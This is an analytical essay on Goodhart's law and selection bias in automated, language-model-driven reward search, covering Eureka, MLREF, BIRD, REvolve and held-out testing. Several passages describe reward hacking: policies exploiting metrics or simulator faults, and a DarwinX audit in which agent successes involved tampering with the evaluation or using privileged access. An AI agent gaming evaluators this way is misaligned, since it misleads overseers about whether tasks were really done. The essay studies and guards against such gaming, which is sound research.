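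*Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest form to beat, since Bayesian reasoning can correct for it. The correction is the same shrinkage as for a lucky score, but the designer needs to know how much the gap between the metric and what was intended varies between candidates. The designer can't learn that from more training runs. Somebody has to judge how well at least some of the policies do what was intended.

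**Extremal Goodhart** occurs when selection moves beyond the range in which the metric and the goal were correlated. In an invented example, F measures the intended behaviour exactly for ordinary candidates, whose scores average 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.15, but 2% of candidates produce an exploit that scores 1 and achieves none of the intended behaviour.

| Candidates | Winner's expected F | Winner's expected V | Expected gap |
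|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| 16 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| 80 | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| 400 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

F improves at every step, while V rises at first and then collapses. A designer who tested the metric on a few ordinary policies would have found it perfect. V collapses because the chance of encountering a rare exploit grows, and a designer could not predict this from the values of F.

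El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) formalize this distinction in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They call Goodhart's law *weak* when over-optimizing a measure is useless for the true goal and *strong* when it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between the measure and the goal. If very large gaps are more common than a normal distribution would predict, the highest scores come mostly from the gap, and further optimization can harm the goal.

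The damage is limited if the gap is independent of v. Then the covariance between a candidate's rank and its v can't be negative, so the winner is on average at least as good as a random candidate, though it may be worse than the winner of a smaller search. The winner can be worse on average than a random candidate only if the policies with large gaps are also worse at the intended task, as in the table.

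Extreme scores matter more for some metrics than for others. A success rate cannot exceed 1, which limits how far one candidate can outscore the rest. Forward speed has no fixed maximum, so a policy that exploited a fault in the simulator could score far above any real gait.

*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes the causal form as the case where the metric and the goal are correlated but changing one doesn't change the other. In an example from Gao and colleagues, longer answers may be better because they contain more information, but selecting for length alone makes answers longer without making them better. In the kettle task, policies that bring the spout to the bucket may often also pour, because both take skill with the kettle, but bringing the spout closer doesn't by itself make water flow.

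The adversarial form requires an agent that deliberately games the metric. The policy in a reward search never receives F, so it can't be that agent. The language model does receive the values of F and could in principle write rewards designed to exploit the metric, but there is no evidence of this in the experiments described here.

### Whether the metric is the task

A defender of these searches can object that F *is* the task, since by Ma and colleagues' definition of the problem, a policy with a perfect score can't have failed. The objection is especially strong for naturalness. The humanoid's instructions were to run as fast as possible, with no requirement for how it moved its arms. A robot needn't move like a person, and raters judging whether the policy did the task "the way the rater expected" will mark down movements that are merely surprising. Some of the unnatural movements in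 BIRD may be good solutions.

The objection is right about what a benchmark score means, and a method that maximizes F has done what its makers promised. But the objection is less accurate about what designers want. The kettle task's description includes pouring, so a policy that doesn't pour fails the benchmark's stated standard. Hopping backwards isn't walking in any ordinary sense of the word. The BIRD raters' low opinion of the humanoids wasn't only about style, since they gave the clips an average of 0.10 for completion, compared with 0.33 on the metric.

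Other requirements go unstated because everyone takes them for granted. Nobody who asks for a robot that scratches an itch thinks to add that it shouldn't crush the patient's arm. A designer who watched the scratching policy would change F rather than accept the result, and that reaction is a reasonable test of whether a gap exists. If the designer is happy with a strange gait, there is no gap, even if other people find it odd.

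Treating F as the definition of the task also assumes that the designer can write a good F. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), which applies the method to a racing game, points out that a fitness metric can be as hard to design as a reward, because success may be too vague or too complex to express in numbers. F can be much simpler than R because it doesn't have to guide learning, but that simplicity is also why the kettle metric left out the water. An automated search saves the engineer from writing R, but it makes any mistake in F more harmful.

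## Reporting success on the metric that did the selecting

Many papers on reward search report their results on F, the metric that also chose the winning reward. To see what such a result shows, compare the winner w with a reward h that a person wrote, and split each score into the intended part and the metric gap:

$$F_w - F_h = (v_w - v_h) + (g_w - g_h)$$

The search picked w for its high F, so w probably has a larger gap than an ordinary candidate. The search had no effect on h's gap, so w's lead over h on F tends to overstate its lead in intended behaviour. Retraining with both rewards on new seeds doesn't correct this.

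For example, if the gap varies as much as the intended part does, half of the winner's lead over a human reward of average quality comes from the gap. A high score on F shows that the search raises F, but not whether the reward is good in any other sense.

### Eureka against the expert rewards

Ma and colleagues report that Eureka beat the expert rewards on 83% of the 29 tasks, with an average normalized improvement of 52%. They calculated both numbers from F, the same metric they used to rank the candidates during the search.

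The 83% seems to include ties. In the detailed results, Eureka "exceeds or performs on par" with the human rewards on all nine Isaac Gym tasks and 15 of the 20 two-handed ones, or 24 of 29 in total.

The 52% is based on a normalized score:

$$\frac{F_{\text{Eureka}} - F_{\text{Sparse}}}{|F_{\text{Human}} - F_{\text{Sparse}}|}$$

"Sparse" is a policy that PPO trained with F itself as the reward. A score of 0 means the new reward works no better than F, and 1 means it matches the human reward. The formula magnifies gains on tasks where the human reward achieved little. If Sparse never succeeds, a new reward that raises the success rate from the human reward's 10% to 30% scores 3, while one that raises it from 90% to 99% scores 1.1.

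Ma and colleagues limited each score to between 0 and 3 before averaging because a few tasks had extreme scores. But if eight tasks scored at the upper limit and 21 scored exactly at the human level, the average gain would still be 55%, so the 52% average gain may not describe a typical task.

For the two-handed tasks, they also give 95% confidence intervals, based on 100 training runs per method (five for each task's final reward). These intervals reflect chance variation in the final training, but not how much the result would change if someone repeated the searches.

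The comparison supports the claim that, on most of these tasks, a search with up to 400 candidates finds a reward that trains this PPO to at least as high an F as the reward distributed with the benchmark does. That result is useful, but it doesn't show that language models design rewards better than experts do. The experts presumably used some trial and error, but nobody generated hundreds of variants of their rewards and kept the one with the highest F.

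This difference could decide the outcome by itself. If the human reward were one more draw from the language model's distribution, the best of 80 independent candidates would beat it 80 times out of 81. Even a human reward better than 97.8% of what the model writes would lose to the best of 80 about 83% of the time. These figures are only illustrative because they ignore seed noise and the revisions between rounds. But Eureka's progress curves support the same conclusion, since on both benchmarks its best rewards started below the human ones on average and overtook them in later rounds.

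### The missing control

A fairer comparison would search over the human rewards too. The experimenter would keep the terms of each human reward and treat their weights, and any constants inside them, as free parameters. An optimizer would then try 80 settings in each of five runs, with one PPO training per setting, and F would pick the best. After five fresh trainings, this re-weighted reward could be compared with two others:

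- Its lead over the human reward as distributed would measure what the search is worth.
- Eureka's lead over it would measure what the language model's free-form code adds.

Ma and colleagues did not run this control, and neither *MLREF* nor the BIRD benchmark includes it. Google's AutoRL searched over the weights of hand-written terms, but did so before language models could write the competing rewards. The computing time required may be part of the reason. A single Eureka run takes up to a day on a machine with eight A100s, so matching five runs on each of 29 tasks could take up to 145 machine-days.

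The closest experiment in Ma and colleagues' paper starts Eureka from the human reward, which replaces the first round's output. On every two-handed task they selected for this test, the result beat both the human reward and ordinary Eureka. So a search could improve the human rewards. Ma and colleagues suggest that human designers generally know which variables matter but are less good at building rewards from them. The experiment doesn't distinguish poor weights from poor terms, because the language model could rewrite the whole reward. A search over the weights alone would separate the two.

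Ma and colleagues' comparison with L2R, an earlier language-model method, also addresses part of the question. L2R assembles rewards from a set of ready-made terms, which they modelled on the human rewards where they could. After trying the same number of rewards, L2R scored lower than Eureka did in its first round. But L2R's terms all had equal weight, so it chose terms without tuning the balance between them.

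Some evidence suggests that a dedicated search over weights can be efficient. *ERFSL* (2026) separates writing the reward terms from adjusting their weights, and compares this with a Eureka-like baseline that revises whole reward functions. The baseline changed weights in small, rather random steps and needed many more iterations. It tended to raise other weights when it should have lowered the penalty on energy use. However, a language model wrote the rewards in this experiment, so the results do not show how far an expert's reward could improve.

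The control wouldn't settle everything. If a human reward lacks a necessary term, tuning its weights can't supply it, and Eureka's win would be legitimate. A reward with dozens of constants might also need more than 400 trials to tune. Since F would pick the winner on both sides, both winners would tend to have enlarged metric gaps, so the control would equalize the amount of search without showing which reward leads to better behaviour.

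### The case for grading on F

Ma and colleagues have a good defence of their protocol. F came with the benchmarks, so they didn't invent it to suit their method. They used the same F to score the generated and human rewards, and the PPO settings had been tuned for the human ones. They also trained the final policies afresh, which removes the winning run's lucky seed from the score.

Claiming only that Eureka is good at raising F isn't circular, because people normally judge an optimizer by the value it reaches on its objective.

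Broader claims, such as the "human-level reward design" in the title of Ma and colleagues' paper, are harder to support. Scoring generated and human-written rewards on the same metric prevents an unfair choice of metric, but the generated rewards have still had far more search against it. The result also depends on F being right. Relatedly, Cardenoso and Caarls point out that Eureka automates the refinement of rewards but can't define good performance, because it relies on a metric somebody has already written.

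### Equal budgets and fresh training

*MLREF* comes closer to an equal contest because it compares automated searches with one another. It runs its search three times, with nine rounds of three candidates each, and returns the reward from the best run. That makes 81 candidates, compared with 80 for Eureka and about 80 for RF-Agent, so taking the best of three runs gives it no more selection than the other methods. The researchers then train each method's final reward from scratch on five seeds, for longer than during the search.

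Fresh training makes the scores more trustworthy but also shows how uncertain they are. On ten two-handed tasks, *MLREF* averaged 0.708 and Eureka 0.664, which the paper reports as a 6.6% improvement. The differences on individual tasks are much larger and go in both directions. *MLREF* leads by 0.46 on the kettle and 0.36 on lifting a pot, but trails by 0.24 on grasping and placing an object. The reported standard deviations imply that variation across the final seeds alone gives the difference in averages a standard error of about 0.04, nearly as large as the 0.044 improvement.

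The 25.2% improvement on seven other Isaac Gym tasks uses the same normalization as Eureka's headline result, but apparently without the limit of 3, since *MLREF*'s average is 3.288. Without a limit, one task can dominate the average. One of Eureka's rewards scored about 12 on the cabinet task in the original paper, and a score of 12 on one task would add 1.7 to an average over seven.

*MLREF* also reports that simplified versions of its method often produced rewards that scored well in "validation" but poorly at test. The researchers interpret this as overfitting, but the full method's top choice held up on all three tasks they examined. Validation and test both use F but differ in seeds and training length. A drop in score from validation to test can therefore reveal a lucky run or a reward that works only for short training, but not whether F measures what was intended.

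That limitation matters because F influences *MLREF*'s rewards more directly than Eureka's. Each *MLREF* reward is a weighted sum of reusable modules, and the weights depend partly on how closely each module's reward tracked the performance curve during earlier training, so a module whose reward rises along with F gains weight. F therefore helps set the weights in the reward code, in addition to filtering candidates and providing feedback.

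*Beyond Scripted Search* (Li, Tan and Wang, 2026) replaces the fixed search procedure with a language-model agent that reads the full record of past training runs and decides what to try next. The paper compares the agent with five other searches, including Eureka, REvolve and RF-Agent, and allows each 128 candidates per task, or 72 for locomotion. On ten two-handed tasks, the agent averaged a success rate of 0.918, compared with 0.792 for Eureka, the best of the others. The comparison on these ten tasks did not include any human-written reward, tuned or untuned.

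The main results give each method's best score so far in the search, so they include some selection bias. Even with equal budgets, this bias is larger for a method that writes many candidates close to its best than for one that writes only a few. With seed noise of 0.05, the luckiest of 60 equally good candidates gains about 0.12, and the luckiest of five about 0.06. Li and colleagues report that their agent writes better candidates on average, so its score may well be more inflated. But the effect is too small to explain the largest differences, such as 0.984 against Eureka's 0.527 on grasping and placing.

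Their power-grid task shows how a held-out score can still be circular. The score comes from 16 scenarios kept out of policy training. But as they define the method, it also ranks candidate rewards by the task's score, so those scenarios seem to have helped choose the winning reward.

### When the ranking signal and the score differ

Outside Meta-World, BIRD's supervised searches rank candidates by the reference reward, while the final comparison uses a separate score. The table shows how much the two differ.

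| Suite | Ranking signal in supervised searches | Reported score |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | Success flag | Share of episodes in which the success flag comes on |
| MuJoCo (half-cheetah) | Forward velocity minus a control cost | Forward distance |
| Assistax | Distance to target, orientation, speed, contact force and control cost | Share of steps with the tool at its target and a force condition met |
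| HumanoidBench (walking) | Posture × speed × low effort | Forward speed, capped at 1 metre per second |

Results on Meta-World are as circular as Eureka's. On MuJoCo, the score used for selection and the reported metric differ little, because forward velocity adds up to forward distance. In pole balancing, one point per upright step is the same measure as time spent upright. The two differ more on Assistax, where a policy can collect ranking points by getting close to the target without touching it.

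A separate score can be a less demanding test than the signal that ranked the candidates. On HumanoidBench, the reported score for walking keeps only that signal's speed term and drops the terms for posture and effort, so a humanoid that moved forward at the target speed would get full marks in any posture.

### High scores without access to the metric

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* includes a more informative comparison. It introduces ERA-U, an unsupervised search that adds five simple choices to RDA, such as giving the judge state information along with the video frames and keeping the current best reward until another beats it. Like RDA, ERA-U ranks candidates by a vision-language model's rating, and it never has access to the benchmark score. A supervised version, ERA-S, differs only in ranking candidates by the signals in the table.

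The researchers compared every run of each method with every run of the others on the same task, and converted the wins into chess-style ratings. Across 21 tasks, ERA-S ranked first and ERA-U second. They claim that ERA-U ranks above every earlier supervised method except REvolve, which they presumably exclude because its margin of error overlaps with ERA-U's. A search can evidently score well on the metric without having access to it.

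ERA-U's scores also mean something different from Eureka's. In the normal model, suppose that F and the model's rating have independent errors, each varying as much as the intended behaviour does. The best of 16 candidates by F leads the average by 0.25 on F and by 0.125 in intended behaviour. The best of 16 by the rating also leads by 0.125 in intended behaviour, but by only 0.125 on F, because selecting by the rating doesn't favour errors that raise F. The two winners are equally good at the intended task, but a ranking by F would put the first far ahead. An unsupervised method that scores about as well on F as methods that select by F is therefore probably better at the intended task than its score suggests.

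This reasoning fails if the judge and the metric have the same flaws. If both score a flailing gait as walking, selecting by the judge's rating will also widen the gap in F.

ERA-U has other advantages over the earlier supervised methods. For example, it starts each policy from the best one so far, while Eureka trains every policy from scratch. The comparison with ERA-S is cleaner because only the ranking signal changes. Every method reached the maximum on the pole task. On the other 20 tasks, ERA-S had the highest average on nine and ERA-U on three, with a tie on one. Access to the ranking signals seems to help, though part of that advantage may come from fitting the score better rather than from better behaviour.

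### Choosing the search method by the metric

ERA-U never used the benchmark score during a search, but the researchers used it to design ERA-U. They tried 24 configurations of the search program and scored each by its average task success on four Meta-World tasks: pick-place, push, peg insertion and drawer opening. Choosing the search program this way adds a third loop around the other two.

The selection bias formula also applies here. The intervals in the paper suggest a standard error of about 0.06 for each configuration's lead over RDA. If all 24 configurations had been exactly as good as RDA, the luckiest would still have led by about 0.12. ERA-U led by 0.21, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.32, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation. But given how much the 24 results varied, shrinkage would reduce the estimate to about 0.13. The researchers also stopped when they reached a lead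 above 0.2, which adds to the bias.

It is also hard to tell which change produced the lead. The configuration that ERA-U was built on led RDA by only 0.01, and the last step changed three things at once. It kept the checkpoint where the candidate's own reward peaked, turned off early stopping, and raised the number of trainings to the full 40.

The researchers recalculated the ranking without the four development tasks, then also left out three more tasks they had used at some point during development. ERA-S and ERA-U stayed in first and second place both times. This is good evidence that the design isn't just fitted to four tasks, and ERA-S strengthens it because nobody tuned ERA-S separately.

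The stricter check provides weaker evidence than one might expect from 14 tasks. All methods tie on the pole task, and the published methods were already close to the ceiling on the Meta-World tasks that remain. Four of the 14 tasks (opening and closing a window, Hopper and Reacher) were also in the study of 30 design choices, which prompted the work on ERA-U. In that study, keeping the peak checkpoint helped most clearly. Much of the independent evidence therefore comes from four Assistax and two HumanoidBench tasks, with five searches per method on each. The choice of checkpoint has no effect on Assistax, because the simulator evaluates each policy only at the end of training.

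BIRD documents all 24 configurations, so readers can estimate this bias. Anyone who develops a search method on a benchmark makes similar choices about prompts, round sizes or feedback formats. If a paper reports only the final version, readers can't tell how many others the researchers tried.

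## What to hold out of the search, and how long it stays valid

A held-out test is an evaluation whose results have influenced no choice made during the search. This independence is nearly always partial. Seed noise, fit to one learning context, and the metric gap can all contribute to the winner's score, and what a test can detect depends on which of these it draws afresh.

### Five things to hold out

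| Held out | How to test | Detects | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training seeds | Train new policies on the winning reward | A lucky training run | Fit to one learner or simulator; metric gap |
| Start states and environments | Run the policy, or retrain, under layouts and physics that the search never used | Fit to particular layouts or to one simulator | Fit to one learner; metric gap; shortcuts absent from every test environment |
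| Learners | Retrain with another algorithm or other settings | A reward that suits only one learner | Fit to one simulator; metric gap |
| Tasks | Run the whole search on tasks that played no part in its development | A search method tuned to its benchmark | Faults in the reward for any one task |
| Metric | Score the winner's policies on a second measure | Metric gap | Errors that both measures share |

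A new environment can test either the policy or the reward. Running the finished policy there tests whether it still works; DrEureka's robot, for example, fell at the starting line. To test whether the reward still leads to learning the task, a new policy has to be trained there. Metoyer's agents were retrained from scratch in a world with a shortcut, so their failure was due to the reward.

Holding out tasks usually tests the search program, because most reward code refers to the objects of one task and can't run on another. BIRD's ranking without its development tasks was this kind of test.

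A lower score on a held-out test doesn't prove overfitting, because the new conditions may be harder. A second learner, for example, might do badly with every reward. The designer should therefore test a comparison reward, such as the reference reward, under the same conditions and check whether the winner's lead over it shrinks. LEARN-Opt's results on unseen seeds are hard to interpret partly because they lack this comparison for seed 42.

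Holding out a metric takes the least compute, because the policies already exist and only need to be scored again. For the kettle task, the held-out metric could be the number of balls in the bucket. For the arm that scratches an itch, it could be the peak force. In an unsupervised search such as ERA-U, the benchmark's own score already serves as a held-out metric.

The second metric's errors should be unrelated to those of F. In the running example, where the intended part and the gap vary equally, the best of 16 candidates leads by 0.25 on F but by only 0.125 on a second metric with unrelated errors, so the drop measures the whole gap. If the two metrics' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the lead drops only to 0.19, which measures half the gap. A drop is therefore best read as a lower limit on the gap.

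### Three sets for 80 candidates

A score on the test set used to choose the winner is biased in the winner's favor. The usual solution in machine learning is to use three sets of conditions. The search runs on the first, the designer re-ranks a few finalists on the second (the *validation set*), and the single winner is tested once on the third.

Suppose the true success rates of 80 candidate rewards average 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and seed noise has the same standard deviation. The table gives approximate averages under the normal model.

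| Stage | Rewards | Training runs | Leader's measured success | Leader's true success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 80 | 80 (one each) | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Validation | Top 5 | 25 (five each) | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Test | 1 | 10 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The two extra stages add 35 training runs, or 44% of the number used in the search. The validation score is still about 0.03 too high, and it would be about 0.09 too high if each finalist got one validation run instead of five.

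The calculation covers only seed noise, but the three sets can differ in more than their seeds. Each should have its own start positions and, if the policy must handle variation, its own values for friction and mass. Someone who plans to publish the reward code should also include a second learner in the test. Because F scores all three stages, the final test should also include a second metric, or people who judge the policies by watching them.

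If the test result is disappointing, the designer can report it or start again. Testing the runner-up on the same test set turns that set into a second validation set, so the next winner will need to be tested under new conditions.

### Why more episodes don't replace more seeds

A policy that succeeds in 80% of 100 episodes has a success rate with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{100}} = 0.04$$

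This is the uncertainty about that one policy. A claim about the reward also has to allow for seed noise. With k policies, h episodes for each, an average success rate p and seed noise σ, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{k} + \frac{p(1-p) - \sigma^2}{k\,h}}$$

Only the second term shrinks when h grows. For p = 0.8 and σ = 0.10:

| Policies | Episodes for each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
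| 1 | 100 | 0.107 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.100 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.034 |

Ten policies with ten episodes each give half the error of one policy with 100 episodes, for the same total number of episodes. Running a hundred times as many episodes for a single policy barely reduces the error. Episodes take much less compute than training runs, so it is tempting to report a very precise figure for one policy as if it described the reward.

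If a reward's success varies between learners with a standard deviation of 0.10, testing it with one learner leaves a standard error of at least 0.10 in any claim about learners in general, no matter how many seeds are run. Testing it with two learners lowers that error to 0.07 at best.

### When test results guide the next choice

A held-out set stops being independent once somebody acts on its results. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, worked out how much a set can be reused and still give valid results. The number of tests matters less than whether each test depends on the results of earlier ones.

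Suppose a designer fixes a list of 80 policies in advance and runs them all on the same randomly drawn scenarios. By a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality), about 1,600 scenarios are enough to put all 80 measured success rates within 0.05 of the true ones, with 95% probability. For 8,000 policies, about 2,500 are enough. This guarantee no longer holds if the designer looks at the result for one policy before creating the next. A cautious designer would then draw new scenarios for every test, which takes about 129,000 scenarios for 80 policies.

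In *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues show the danger of reusing held-out data with an example in which there is nothing to learn. The training and held-out sets each contain 10,000 examples, and each example has 10,000 random attributes and a label decided by a coin toss. An analyst picks the 500 attributes that correlate best with the label in the training data, drops those whose correlation the held-out data don't confirm, and combines the rest into a classifier. The classifier is more than 63% accurate on the held-out data but only 50% accurate on new data. A team does much the same when it tests changes to a search prompt one at a time on the same held-out layouts and keeps the ones that seem to help.

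Their remedy is to let the held-out set reveal less. The analyst puts each question to an algorithm called Thresholdout, which has access to both sets and works as follows:

1. It compares the average on the training data with the average on the held-out data.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, to which it adds some random noise, it returns the training average. The analyst learns only that the two roughly agree.
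3. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out average with noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. Once the budget is gone, it stops answering.

The number of questions the method can answer safely grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the number of answers that count against the budget grows more slowly than the square of that size. In a reward search, a question would be a policy's success rate, and the two sets would be the search scenarios and the held-out scenarios. But the constants in the proof are far too large for this use. With a tolerance of 0.05, a hundred questions and a budget of one, they require more than half a million scenarios, and a designer who can generate that many may as well draw fresh ones for each test. Dwork and colleagues used much looser settings in their experiment, and the method still prevented the false 63%.

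A second argument of theirs is easier to apply. Ten yes-or-no answers can come out in at most $2^{10}$, or 1,024, ways, so they can lead the designer to at most 1,024 different final rewards, and a bound that covers all of those covers whichever one the designer picks. At a tolerance of 0.05, each yes-or-no answer costs about 140 extra scenarios:

$$\frac{\ln 2}{2 \times 0.05^2} \approx 139$$

A success rate reported to three decimals can take about a thousand values, so it can reveal as much about the held-out set as ten pass-or-fail answers. A designer who must consult the same held-out set repeatedly should therefore ask only whether a candidate passes a fixed threshold.

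A simulator can supply new seeds and start positions indefinitely, so a designer has no good reason to reuse old ones in held-out tests. But there are only so many widely used learners, benchmark tasks and sensible second metrics, so the designer can't keep replacing those with new ones.

The second metric is the most likely to lose its validity, because designers will naturally use it as a veto. Suppose that 80% of the top candidates exploit F, and that the second metric catches 90% of the exploits and passes every sound policy. A designer who discards flagged candidates until one passes will select an exploit 29% of the time. That is much better than 80%, but well above the 10% that the detection rate might suggest. Because the veto makes the second metric part of the selection, judging the candidate that passes requires a third metric.

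### Evidence from evolutionary program search

Some recent measurements of in-loop and held-out scores come from a neighbouring field, evolutionary program search. There, a language model rewrites programs, an evaluator scores them, and the best ones are used to produce further versions. No policy is trained between rewriting and scoring, so the results apply to reward search only by analogy.

*DarwinX* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) evolved the *harness* of a language-model agent, meaning its prompts, tools and control flow, without changing the model. It searched on 94 command-line tasks from TerminalWorld and held out 41 others for a single test at the end. The score rose from 0.505 to 1.000 during the search, but the final harness solved only 68.3% of the held-out tasks.

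Zhang and colleagues attribute this 31.7-point difference to overfitting, but the difference alone can't establish that because the two scores cover different tasks. The starting scores are more informative. The original harness already solved 61.0% of the held-out tasks, so they were, if anything, the easier group. The in-loop score then gained 49.5 points, while the held-out score gained 7.3. Most of the improvement didn't carry over, though the exact ratio of the two gains means little because the search adaptively chose the tasks used for the in-loop score.

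The held-out gain is also uncertain because it is only three tasks, from 25 to 28. Even if the new harness solved every task the old one did plus three more, an exact test would give a p-value of 0.25. A second model also gained three tasks, which makes a real improvement more plausible. Four specialized versions with high in-loop scores solved 24 to 27 of the held-out tasks, close to the original 25.

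*Competing at Every Price Point with Agentic Evolution over a Menu* (Borthwick, 2026) reports an apparently opposite result. Its system, RoboPhD, evolves programs that can call several language models, for data-science coding and literature search. It had only 100 and 66 examples to learn from, respectively, few enough to memorize. Borthwick measured the held-out score at five points in each of four runs, from the starting program to the final winner, and it rose at every step.

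The two results are compatible because they concern different quantities. Borthwick looked for a held-out score that falls while the search score climbs. Zhang and colleagues examined the gap between the two scores. DarwinX's held-out score also rose, so it passes Borthwick's test, and Borthwick's curves don't show how far the search scores exceeded the held-out scores. The held-out score can rise while the gap widens, because a larger search increases both the winner's true lead and the amount by which its search score overstates that lead.

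RoboPhD's design may also have kept the gap small. Every round drew a new random batch of examples, and the final choice depended on a rating built up over many rounds. The language model's instructions gave performance on unseen problems as the goal. Selection was also mild, since a run lasted 14 to 23 rounds and each round added one new program. Neither study varied these features one at a time, so we can't tell which mattered.

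There is some evidence on how much feedback to give the language model, which is a related choice. In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) evolved a program that schedules computing jobs on cheap but unreliable cloud machines. Costs fell by 7.7% when the model received only the overall result, by 13.0% when it also received the five worst cases, and by 10.2% when it received a full breakdown of every case. Cheng and colleagues attribute the smaller saving with the full breakdown to overfitting, and recommend diverse tests and a separate validation set. Their own final evaluation on this problem seems to have included the 30% of cases used in the search. If the scores on those cases were 10 points too high, the reported average would be 3 points too high.

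Accepting changes only after validation doesn't guarantee progress, because validation only filters out bad proposals. In *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that learn only from their failed attempts. The agents often solved tasks they had previously failed, but their success on unseen tasks stayed flat or fell. SkillOpt, which keeps a new skill only if it improves a validation score, fluctuated less than the other two methods, but its gains on unseen tasks were also small.

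Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* similarly recommends that users of AlphaEvolve, Google's system for evolving programs, validate winning programs on held-out data after the experiment. This is meant to guard against programs that exploit the evaluator through leaked test data or floating-point edge cases. New data would expose a program that had memorized leaked answers, but might not expose one that exploits a rounding fault, because the same evaluator would make the same mistake again. The page also recommends fixed random seeds, but a program can still score well by luck on the chosen seeds.

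DarwinX's web-browsing experiment held out the metric. During the search, a language model judged attempts at 300 synthetic tasks. For the final test, fixed programs checked the results of 1,260 other tasks, and the success rate rose from 53.0% with the original harness to 94.4% with the evolved one. Zhang and colleagues then audited how the agents had succeeded, using code analysis, a second language model as judge, and people for the unresolved cases. They rejected 120 of the original harness's successes and 17 of the evolved harness's. Many of the 120 had involved tampering with the evaluation or using privileged access.

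Without the rejected successes, the rates were 43.5% and 93.0%. The gap between the pass rate and legitimate success shrank from 9.5 points to 1.4 as the score rose, so the pass rates alone would have understated the improvement by eight points. Selection therefore doesn't always widen a metric gap. The search had no access to the verdicts of the final checking programs, so it couldn't select harnesses for fooling them, although safeguards that blocked some shortcuts may also have helped narrow the gap.

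## Human and model judges, inside the search and after it

Zhang and colleagues used human and model judges after DarwinX had finished searching. Many reward searches use judges earlier, because a person or a vision-language model can watch a video of a policy and recognize careful driving or a natural gait without needing a formula for it.

A judge can write feedback for the language model, select candidates, or grade the policy that the search returns. A judge who selects candidates replaces F, and as with any other metric, the argmax then favours policies that the judge rates too highly. Feedback also steers the search, but more loosely, because the language model may ignore it. The final grade is therefore a held-out test only if it comes from a judge who neither selected candidates nor wrote feedback.

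Searches divide the work between people and models in different ways. In one Eureka experiment, Ma and colleagues had a person write the feedback. *REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024) let people select the reward code as well.

| Search | Writes feedback | Selects | Grades the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka | A script that reports F and training statistics | F | F |
| Eureka with human feedback | A person | Nobody (one reward per round) | 20 students from outside the project |
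| REvolve | Ten evaluators per generation | The same evaluators | New evaluators, and a hand-written score |
| RDA, as run in BIRD | A vision-language model and a text model | The vision-language model | The benchmark score |

### A gait revised through comments

Ma and colleagues tested human feedback on the humanoid running task, where the success metric does not measure gait. In each round, the language model wrote one reward function, and a person's comment on the resulting behaviour replaced the automatic report.

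| Reward | What the policy did | What the person asked for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Squat jumps | Forward running |
| 2 | A "duck walk", with alternating legs and a very low torso | Upright running |
| 3 | Hopping on one foot | Upright running |
| 4 | (The comment was about the code) | The return of a penalty for a low torso, which the latest revision had dropped |

They then showed two videos in random order to 20 graduate and undergraduate students who had no part in the research. One showed the policy from the fifth reward, and the other showed the policy from the best reward of the original search. A large majority preferred the fifth reward's policy, although it ran slightly slower. Ma and colleagues describe its gait as safer and more stable.

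F ranks these two policies in the opposite order, so the students' votes are direct evidence of a gap between the metric and what people like. The result is more striking because the preferred gait took four comments and five rewards to produce, while the other policy won a search of up to 400 candidates. However, the students gave a general preference, while the task description asked for speed. A designer who wanted the fastest humanoid could reasonably prefer F's ranking.

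The students provide an independent judgment of these two policies, but only running more searches could show whether another five rounds of comments would produce an equally good gait.

Approval of the gait also doesn't mean that the reward code works as labeled. The second reward has a penalty for "both feet off the ground", but the two numbers it checks are forces on joints, not contact forces on the feet, according to the observation layout that Ma and colleagues print. Its reward for "alternating leg movements" compares two joint positions at a single moment, so a fixed pose could earn it. Ma and colleagues kept the comments colloquial so that writing them would take no expertise, but whoever wrote the fourth comment had read the code closely enough to notice a missing line.

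### Preferences as the fitness metric

In REvolve, people do the selecting. Hazra and colleagues argue that in tasks such as driving, people know more about good behaviour than they can put into words, so a hand-written F will miss part of it. They tested the method on a simulated car, a humanoid and a robot hand that opens a door.

In each generation, ten evaluators each compare 20 pairs of video clips, 30 to 40 seconds long, and pick the better clip or declare a tie. They also tick boxes for what they liked and what needs work, and a template turns the ticks into text for GPT-4. An Elo system, as in chess, converts the votes into fitness. Every policy starts at 1500. If policies A and B have ratings $r_A$ and $r_B$, the expected result for A and the update after a vote are

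$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_B - r_A)/400}}, \qquad r_A \leftarrow r_A + 32\,(s - E_A)$$

where s is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. A win between equals is worth 16 points, and a win against a policy rated 200 points higher is worth 24. Evaluators also compare policies from different generations, which keeps the ratings on one scale as the policies improve.

A search runs for seven generations of 16 rewards, spread over 13 islands. GPT-4 creates a new reward by changing one component of a parent or combining the best components of two parents. The islands start with barely more than one reward each, so the rule that a new reward must match its island's average at first compares it with only one or two earlier rewards.

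Human judging takes much less time than training. If an evaluator watches both clips in full, 200 comparisons take about four hours, while training one generation of driving policies took about 50 hours on 16 A100 processors.

For the final comparison, Hazra and colleagues recruited new evaluators to rate the best policy from each method. Versions labeled "Auto" used a hand-written fitness score and automatic feedback instead of people.

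| Source of the policy | Driving | Humanoid | Door opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 1586 | – | – |
| REvolve | 1575 | 1586 | 1594 |
| REvolve Auto | 1529 | 1514 | 1524 |
| Eureka with human judges | 1499 | 1557 | 1522 |
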